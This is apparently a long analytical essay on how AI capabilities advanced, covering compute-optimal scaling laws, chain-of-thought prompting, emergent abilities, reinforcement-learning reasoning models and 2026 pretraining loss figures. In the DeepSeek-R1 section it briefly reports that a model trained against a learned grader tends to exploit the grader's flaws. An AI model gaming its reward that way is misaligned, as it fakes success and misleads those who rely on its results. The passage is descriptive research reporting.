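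Later work suggests that other details mattered more. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) started from a close copy of the 2020 setup and corrected one thing at a time. The copy gave an exponent of about 0.88, which matches the 2020 result before its batch-size adjustment to 0.73. Counting the compute used by the network's last layer reduced the copy's exponent to 0.70. The 2020 runs had also raised the learning rate over their first 1.6 billion tokens, which is far too long for a tiny model, and fixing this gave 0.60. Tuning the optimizer for each model size gave 0.52. These last runs used no learning-rate decay, so the schedule was probably not the main problem.

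*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reached a similar answer by simulation. Embeddings make up a large share of a small model's parameters, about half in a model with 20 million. The simulation assumed the 2022 law, left embeddings out of the parameter count, and used only model sizes like those of 2020. It produced an exponent close to 0.73, the 2020 figure. That figure described small models fairly well, but it was a mistake to extend it to large ones.

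The 2022 paper also had an error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the color of its dot, and fitted the formula again. The published constants did not fit these points and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The stated confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow that it would have required around 600,000 training runs.

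Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two causes. The fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have summed them, as one of the 2022 authors confirmed. Rounding did further damage: shortening the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical data set. The corrected formula is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

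This gives an exponent of 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. The practical advice was right even though the best-known equation behind it was wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that the advice holds under a range of changes to the analysis. Researchers are still improving the formula. On one data set, *Skaling* (2026) reports about a third of the 2022 formula's error when extrapolating in model size.

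### The same compute under both rules

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules at 10^21 FLOP, where the optimal model size is 4.68 billion parameters under the 2020 law and 2.86 billion under theirs. They trained a model of about each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss. Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP is 576 times larger, so the 2020 rule multiplies model size by 576^0.73, or about 103, and the 2022 rule by 576^0.5, or 24. The 6 × N × D rule then gives the number of tokens, and the corrected formula gives the loss.

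| Compute | Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 2020 | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 0.497 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 2022 | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 0.488 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | 2020 | 480 billion | 200 billion | 0.195 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP | 2022 | 69 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 |

The last row nearly matches Chinchilla. The better rule gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 percent at 10^21 FLOP and a factor of 3.4 at Gopher's budget, so the gain depends on scale.

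Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but they use the uncorrected 2022 constants and a conversion of the 2020 rule that calls for larger models. With the corrected constants and Hoffmann and colleagues' version of the 2020 rule, the gain at that level is about 1.5. Developers probably gained less than the comparison of rules suggests, because they had not fully followed the 2020 advice. The corrected formula implies that Gopher wasted about half of its compute and GPT-3 somewhat less.

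Even the higher figure is small compared with the growth of compute. At the historical rate of 4.1-fold a year, a factor of 3.7 is worth about 11 months of growth and a factor of 1.5 less than four, so neither is a jump. If nobody had caught the error, it would have wasted much more compute at larger scales. At 10^26 FLOP, following the 2020 rule would use between 17 and 130 times as much compute as necessary, depending on the constants.

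Developers soon moved away from the 2022 rule too, because it minimizes the cost of training but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes how companies came to train small models on much more text than the rule calls for, in one case 15 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

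### What finding a law adds

A company can usually afford to train its largest model only once. Before 2020, a run a hundred times larger than any earlier one might have produced a model no better than a much cheaper one. The 2020 scaling law made the results of such runs more predictable. It also showed that changing the shape of the network brought little improvement. The split it recommended between parameters and text was bad, and several companies followed it to some degree for two years.

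Most of the improvement came from more money and chips. Under the 2020 law, a hundredfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about a fifth. Switching from the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule at Gopher's compute budget cuts the loss by about 2 percent.

This accounting may understate the law's contribution, because without it the spending might have come years later. GPT-3's size followed from the law, at a time when some serious researchers thought more scale was a dead end. Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT-3's authors, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling that followed an age of research, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If the law started that age, it deserves some of the credit for what the money bought. The growth rate of 4.1-fold a year also depends partly on the law, since companies kept buying chips partly because they trusted the curve.

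A delay of many years still seems unlikely. The largest language models had already grown from about 100 million parameters in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, before the law could have had much influence, and each increase had brought some improvement. Other researchers were close to the same result. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) came out a few months before the OpenAI paper, and Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that its formula for the combined effect of model size and data resembles theirs. A delay of a year or two is a reasonable guess, though nobody can test it.

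The episode also gives some idea of how fast a company can act on a new law. OpenAI published GPT-3 four months after the scaling-law paper. It trained the model on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided, so it did not have to build its own data center first. A law found when companies already own much larger clusters could lead to a larger first step. But companies built such clusters in large part because they believed in scaling, so if the 2020 law had been discovered later, less spare hardware might have been available to exploit it.

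## Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022

In January 2022, nine researchers at Google showed that a large language model solves far more math problems if the examples in its prompt include the intermediate steps. They called the method chain-of-thought prompting. It needed no new training, so it immediately improved how well existing models solved such problems. This makes it the closest real precedent for a sudden capability gain, although the improvement was large only on some kinds of task.

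### One problem, two prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Before asking how many apples are left, the user shows the model a solved problem in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, so he ends up with 11.

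In a standard prompt, the solution to the tennis problem is just 11, and the model incorrectly answers that the cafeteria has 27 apples. In a chain-of-thought prompt, the solution explains that two cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then follows the same style, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gets the right answer.

The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them to prompt several families of models, including Google's PaLM and LaMDA and a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

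| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The largest PaLM narrowly beat the previous record of 55 percent, set by a GPT-3 that its developers had trained on such problems and paired with a second model to check the answers. Small models got slightly worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. The result did not depend much on who wrote the examples. When two other members of the team wrote their own versions, LaMDA scored 15.5 and 17.6 percent.

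Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got much of the gain without examples in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. GPT-3's score rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, an easier set of multi-step problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. On both tests, this was about four-fifths of the improvement that eight worked examples gave over the question alone.

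Accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5 percent, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8 percent and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5 percent. An instruction to split the problem into steps gave 72.2 percent. Two other researchers had published that instruction in 2021 without measuring its effect on a range of tasks, so it had been in print for about a year before anyone knew how large a gain it produced.

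### Why written steps help

The usual explanation for why chain-of-thought prompting works is based on the structure of the transformer. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, and results from an upper layer can reach a lower one only through the token the model writes, which enters at the bottom of the stack when the model produces the next one. A model that must answer at once therefore has a fixed number of successive steps, however hard the question is. If it writes out intermediate results, it gets another pass through the stack for every token.

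Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit for Gemma 3, a family of Google models. They break the network into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation has to wait for the one before. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the sequence behind a single token is at most

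11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

operations long, where T is the number of tokens in the text. With 1,024 tokens the limit is 11,522, and with 128 times as much text it is only 11,662. Reading more text gives the model a great deal more to do in parallel but hardly any more steps in sequence. Writing 1,000 tokens before the answer, by contrast, raises the limit to more than 11 million. These are upper bounds, and a real model may use far less of the depth.

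Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They compared transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. With T written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. If T is large enough, this includes everything an ordinary computer can do in a reasonable time.

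This proof assumes that the network rounds its numbers to a fixed number of digits. If the numbers are somewhat more precise, the advantage of written steps depends on a widely believed conjecture about circuits, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that written steps add essentially no power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length (about ten steps for 1,000 tokens), whereas adding layers at that rate probably does add power.

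Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was repeated squaring, in which the model squares a number, divides the result by a fixed number, and squares the remainder. With a starting number of 3 and a divisor of 11, the sequence is 3, 9, 4, 5, 3, and each number depends on the one before. On this task and two others that seem to need serial work, shallow transformers succeeded when they wrote out intermediate steps. Without those steps, transformers needed many layers or failed altogether. The fourth task, modular addition, can be done in parallel, and a shallow network solved it without written steps.

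The theory covers what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters, not what it learns in training. It also cannot fully explain the apples problem, which takes only two steps, few enough to fit within a network thousands of operations deep. More likely, the large models had learned to do each step but not to chain them together silently, and writing out the steps let them do one familiar calculation at a time.

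Wei and colleagues tested alternative prompts on LaMDA, which scored 6.5 percent on GSM8K with standard prompts and 14.3 percent when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. When it wrote a row of dots instead, it scored 6.4 percent, so extra tokens alone did not help. That fits the serial explanation, since a dot is the same whatever the model has computed and so carries no result back to the first layer. Writing the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1 percent, which suggests that the examples did more than activate relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation before the answer gave 5.4 percent, probably because translating the word problem into an equation was the hard part.

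### A gain in models that already existed

OpenAI presented GPT-3 in May 2020, and two years later Kojima and colleagues found that the original version also improved sharply when told to think step by step. The model had this ability throughout those two years, but no one had made full use of it. The best GPT-3 results came from a newer version, whose training data OpenAI has not published and which may have included worked solutions. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

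A better prompt works the same day on every copy of a model, and anyone who can type a question can use it, whereas a better training method reaches users only when somebody trains a new model. Chain-of-thought prompting takes more compute per answer because the model writes a paragraph instead of a number. It was an early, simple way to use test-time compute, and using more helped further. When researchers had PaLM solve each GSM8K problem many times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 56.9 to 74.4 percent.

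Prompting is one of several ways to improve a model's performance after its original training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on prompting, tool use, programs that call a model repeatedly, methods for choosing among several answers, and training on better data. They estimate that most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. At the historical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, those increases in compute would take about 14 months and a little over two years, respectively. Fine-tuning, where a technique needs it, typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

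Davidson and colleagues point out that such techniques are hard to govern because so many people could apply them. They also limit safety testing, since developers can test a model before release only with the techniques known at the time. A model that passes may later become more capable without any change to its parameters.

### How large the gain was

PaLM offers a rough check in terms of training compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a second 2022 paper led by Jason Wei, lists about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP for the 62-billion-parameter model and 2.5 × 10^24 for the largest, or 8.6 times as much. With worked examples, the smaller model scored 29.9 percent on GSM8K, well above the larger model's 17.9 percent without them. On this test, chain of thought was equivalent to more than 8.6 times the training compute, or over 18 months of growth. The largest PaLM scored 56.9 percent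 with chain of thought, but the equivalent in compute is unknown because nobody had trained a model big enough to reach that score without written steps.

But GSM8K was close to the best case. Wei and colleagues ran ten math and commonsense tests on both sizes of PaLM. The smaller model with working beat the larger one without it on only three: GSM8K, a test of whether sentences about sports are plausible, and (by about one point) MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems. On problems that take a single operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1 percent with or without working. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, working lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5 to 73.5 percent.

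Some apparent gains came from how the prompt requested the answer. Kojima and colleagues report that adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-3's score from 12.7 to 54.8 percent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. But the model scored 54.3 percent without any reasoning when the prompt used a different phrase to request the answer. The gain on MultiArith remained after the same change.

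In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of model scores with and without written reasoning from 110 papers. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 percent with it and 56.1 percent without. They then ran 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a test covering many subjects, as much as 95 percent of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

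Most of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting was in carrying out calculations, and a model did better if it wrote a formal plan and passed it to an ordinary solver program. These results cover only prompting, not the gains from training models to reason at length, which developers have since done.

The models also had to be large enough. Chain of thought began to help LaMDA at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, a level that GPT-3 passed in 2020. The same prompts would probably not have helped the models of 2018. The jump on math problems in 2022 was therefore partly due to a delay, since two years of scaling had built up an ability that nobody was measuring properly.

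By 2024, Sprague and colleagues note, systems such as ChatGPT wrote out their reasoning by default when given a problem that called for it. Users therefore had much less to gain from adding an instruction to reason step by step.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Chain of thought was one of many examples in a wider argument about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the curve for small models. In the well-known case of three-digit addition, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 percent and the 175-billion version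 got 80 percent.

Another case is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the design or the training method might be at fault. PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness comes mostly from how researchers score answers. A score that requires every token to be right magnifies small gains in accuracy per token. For a five-token answer, raising that accuracy from 50 to 75 to 95 percent raises the score from 3 to 24 to 77 percent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.25 to 0.25.

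Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, and the sudden rise became smooth. When they used more test problems, even the small models did better than chance under the original, stricter score. They also examined the claimed cases of sudden improvement in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92 percent used one of two all-or-nothing scores.

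Wei, Tay and their co-authors had anticipated part of this in the emergence paper. They checked six BIG-bench tasks and found that loss improved in small models while scores stayed near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not predict the model size at which scores would start to rise.

Later experiments found that some abrupt changes remain under smooth scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared them by pretraining loss. On eight of twelve tests, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and GSM8K, models of every size stayed at the level of guessing until loss reached about 2.2, and then began to improve. For MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, the threshold remained when the researchers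 scored the probability of the right option instead of counting correct answers. The value 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, but a threshold in loss would mean that a new skill can appear with no visible break in a smooth scaling law.

Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models trained to add numbers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a training run's random choices. The results fell into separate clusters, even with a continuous score. Two models of the same size can therefore have quite different abilities, which training only one model per size would not reveal.

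By November 2026, the argument had narrowed. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that scoring explains some but not all of the reported cases, and that researchers still cannot say which abrupt changes in behavior reflect a real change inside the model.

The choice of score also affects how large the gain from prompting looks. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 17.9 to 56.9 percent. If a problem takes three steps and every one must be right, that corresponds to a rise in reliability per step from about 56 to 83 percent. This is a less dramatic change, but the final score is what matters to someone who needs the right answer.

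## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, 2024 onwards

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained to produce long chains of thought by rewarding it for correct answers. This training strengthens whatever ways of reasoning solve the practice problems, whereas prompting can only draw out those a model has already learned. It gave developers two uses for compute that they had hardly tried before: training on practice problems and reasoning before each answer. The first reasoning models put general capability roughly nine months ahead of the old trend, and capability has since risen about twice as fast as before.

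### How a reward for right answers produces reasoning

OpenAI said little about how it trained o1. The best public account of such training is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

DeepSeek started from V3, a pretrained transformer with 671 billion parameters. It trained a first version, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions. The prompt told the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. At every training step, the model received 32 problems, mostly in math, coding and science, and wrote 16 solutions to each. A program checked the final answers, for example by comparing a number with the known result or running code on test cases. A solution earned one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. DeepSeek did not grade the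 reasoning, because a model trained against a learned grader tends to exploit the grader's flaws.

The algorithm then compares each solution with the other 15 for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are right and, ignoring format, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make every token of the right solutions more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. If only one solution is right, its advantage is 3.9, so rare successes have the strongest effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems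 that the model solves only some of the time.

This reward does not depend on length, yet R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Solutions in which the model checked a step, or gave up on a bad approach and tried another, were more often right, so training made these habits more common. The model's score on AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem gave 86.7 percent.

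R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To train R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions that the model had written, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

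DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero and R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours in total, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million used to train V3, although these figures leave out failed experiments. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 on the ECI and R1, released less than four weeks later, at 139.7. The gain of 6.6 points equals about a year of progress at the old rate. It may understate the effect of reasoning training, because DeepSeek had already trained V3 on some solutions from an early reasoning model.

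### The two curves of o1

OpenAI reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) that, with one attempt at each problem, GPT-4o solved about 12 percent of AIME problems and o1 solved 74 percent. It also charted o1's AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning and against test-time compute. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points.

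*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, shows that accuracy rises more slowly with reinforcement learning compute than with test-time compute. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or about 16 points per tenfold increase. Matching the full gain from test-time compute would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 shows about that rate, with accuracy rising from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

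Reinforcement learning and test-time compute also work together. Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the model it was probably developed from, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called 3.6. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model did only somewhat better. The larger gain came from its ability to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. If this holds generally, the most important effect of reinforcement learning was to let models benefit from more test-time compute.

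Anthropic's loss figures fit this account. Citing Kaplan's December 2026 post, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.5. Both o1 and the later o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. So nobody could have forecast o1 by extending the old loss curve.

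### How large the jump was

Epoch AI fitted separate straight lines to the ECI scores of non-reasoning and reasoning models, using only models that set a new record among their kind. The line for non-reasoning models runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and rises by 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models runs from September 2024 to June 2026 and rises by 14 points a year.

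| Model | Release | Reasoning model | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | yes | 136.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | no | 135.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | yes | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | yes | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | yes | 144.6 |
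| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | yes | 162.5 |

On the day the o1 preview came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the old line at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's predicted ranges for new models on the two lines overlap. The full version of o1, released three months later, scored 8.4 points above the old line, or about 16 months ahead.

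Most of the effect came later, from the steeper slope. Extending the old line to June 2026 gives about 144, while the new line reaches 162. The initial gap accounts for only about a quarter of that difference. So the arrival of reasoning models mainly brought faster progress, and the initial gain was too small to count as a jump for the field as a whole.

It looked more like a jump among OpenAI's own models. The company's best model scored 129 in August 2024 and 142.7 in December, a gain that would have taken the frontier more than two years at the old rate. Part of this gain was catching up, because Anthropic and Google already had better non-reasoning models than GPT-4o. The lead did not last. DeepSeek passed the o1 preview after four months, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the full o1 in March 2025, less than four months after o1's release.

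The date of the break is less certain than the two lines suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis that estimated the date from the data, put the change in April 2024, five months before o1. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives rates of about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent around October 2024. Because so few models set records, a fitted date can easily be off by several months, but a break in April could have had causes other than o1.

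In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI checked four measures and found a clear acceleration in three: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from math tests. The trend for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though the data include only about a year of models from before the change.

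The three measures that sped up lean heavily on math and programming, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that models may have improved less on tasks without such checks. The forum essay *General capability* suggests that the ECI and the time horizon may agree because they share a measurement error, since people build benchmarks with current models in mind. That could explain some of the steeper slope, but it doesn't explain well the gap between models built on the same base, such as V3 and R1, or the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 from July 2025, which scored 139.0 without long reasoning and 144.8 with it.

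### One speedup per company

In nostalgebraist's November 2026 breakdown of the ECI by company, OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of progress each roughly doubled once, about a year apart, and then stayed about constant. Because the doublings happened at different companies, they did not make the field's progress four times as fast. OpenAI improved fastest after the first doubling, and Anthropic, which had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before it, improved fastest after the second.

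Epoch AI's scores support this for Anthropic, whose best model improved by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026. The factor for OpenAI is harder to determine. OpenAI's scores rose by about 2 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4o in August 2024, compared with nearly 16 after o1. The factor is two only if the count starts before GPT-4, which was itself a big step up.

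The cause of Anthropic's speedup is disputed. METR studied the company from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the change to AI systems doing AI research. nostalgebraist asks why the speedup could not simply come from large-scale reinforcement learning reaching Anthropic later than OpenAI. Nobody credited OpenAI's 2024 speedup to AI systems doing research, because the models of the time were not good enough.

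The timing is also a difficulty for this view. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, which scored 7.5 points above its predecessor, in February 2025, but the lasting acceleration began more than half a year later. The view holds only if Anthropic used reinforcement learning on a modest scale at first and expanded it greatly in the second half of 2025. That is plausible, but no public figures show it. Outsiders cannot check METR's explanation either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

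If nostalgebraist is right, two leading companies can be a year apart in exploiting the same discovery. Even so, OpenAI did not pull far ahead. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic's best model was 5.6 points behind, or about five months of progress at the new pace.

### Fitting a law to reinforcement learning

For several years developers had laws for pretraining and nothing comparable for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, set out to supply one, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained models on math problems, most of them with 8 billion parameters, and tracked the share of held-out problems solved. An S-curve fitted the results:

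R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, C is the compute used, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model reaches 91 percent of the possible gain at ten times M and 99 percent at a hundred times M, so training beyond that point adds very little.

The curve fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the second half. Many design choices, such as how to average the results over a batch, mainly affected how quickly the model approached the performance ceiling, but others changed the ceiling itself. For example, the program that writes the solutions and the one that updates the parameters calculate slightly different token probabilities, and using higher precision in the last layer to reduce this mismatch raised the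 ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led in short runs fell behind in long ones, so researchers who rely on small experiments can choose the wrong method.

The ceiling applies to one recipe, one base model and one set of problems, and a score on a fixed test has to level off somewhere, so it does not show that reinforcement learning as a whole has a limit. It does suggest that extending the same training will not keep improving a model for long. Further gains would need better base models, harder problems or better recipes, which take research as well as chips.

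### Will the gains run out?

Ord argues that the early gains took little extra compute because reinforcement learning used so little at first. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only about 9 percent. But xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, appears to have used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that point, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

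Ord estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. That increase is not feasible for a model like Grok 4. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more gains from cheap scaling, after which developers would have to rely on longer chains of thought. Longer chains of thought raise the cost of every use of the model, while a developer pays for training only once.

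The slopes behind this estimate come from a few charts, nearly all from OpenAI and many about one math contest. They also show the effect of more compute when methods stay much the same, but methods have improved. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the best ECI score rose by another 9 points, somewhat faster than before. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Faisal. Progress in that period did not depend on the million-fold increases that Ord rules out.

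Some of the progress after 2025 came from pretraining, which Ord had discounted. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* starts from the observation that pretraining had stalled, but pretraining loss fell faster than ever in 2026. This makes it harder to say how much reinforcement learning alone contributed after 2025. Ord may still be right on the narrower point that repeating the first gains, which took little compute, would take a great deal of it.

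The cost of using the models is a separate dispute. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, replied in February 2026 with *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. The cost per task can rise because a model uses more compute for the same work, or because it is given larger tasks that would also cost more to give to a person. Only the first could make AI too expensive to use, and Redwood thinks it explains little of the recent progress. Ord had accepted that if tasks become three times longer each year and costs also triple, AI stays just as cheap relative to people. They disagree over whether costs have grown faster than the tasks.

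In METR's published data, successful runs on tasks near the limit of each model's ability cost about 3 percent of what a person would charge, and that share has not risen from one leading model to the next. Counting a task as completed only if the model finishes it for less than 1/32 of the human cost barely changes how fast the time horizon grows.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that the price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Ord's cost figures cover only models that were the best available at release, and those are the most expensive way to get any given result. Developers can later train a smaller model on the reasoning of a larger one. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions, and it scored 72.6 percent on AIME. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47 percent.

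The 3 percent figure is probably too low for typical work, because successful runs tend to be the cheaper ones. But this bias could hide a rising trend only if it grew from each model to the next.

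## The faster fall in pretraining loss in 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Loss had fallen slowly for more than three years, but from February 2026 it fell about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a gradual slowdown instead. Outsiders do not know the cause, but a rough calculation suggests that OpenAI may mostly have been making up for years in which its pretraining hardly improved.

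### The figures OpenAI published

Pachocki released the data in the post that proposed loss as a common measure for AI developers. OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out text from its own code. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so its losses are lower than those in the scaling-law papers. A summary of the post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing OpenAI's breakthroughs in mathematics. The probability that a model typically assigns to the correct next token therefore rose from 37 percent to 40 and then 47 percent.

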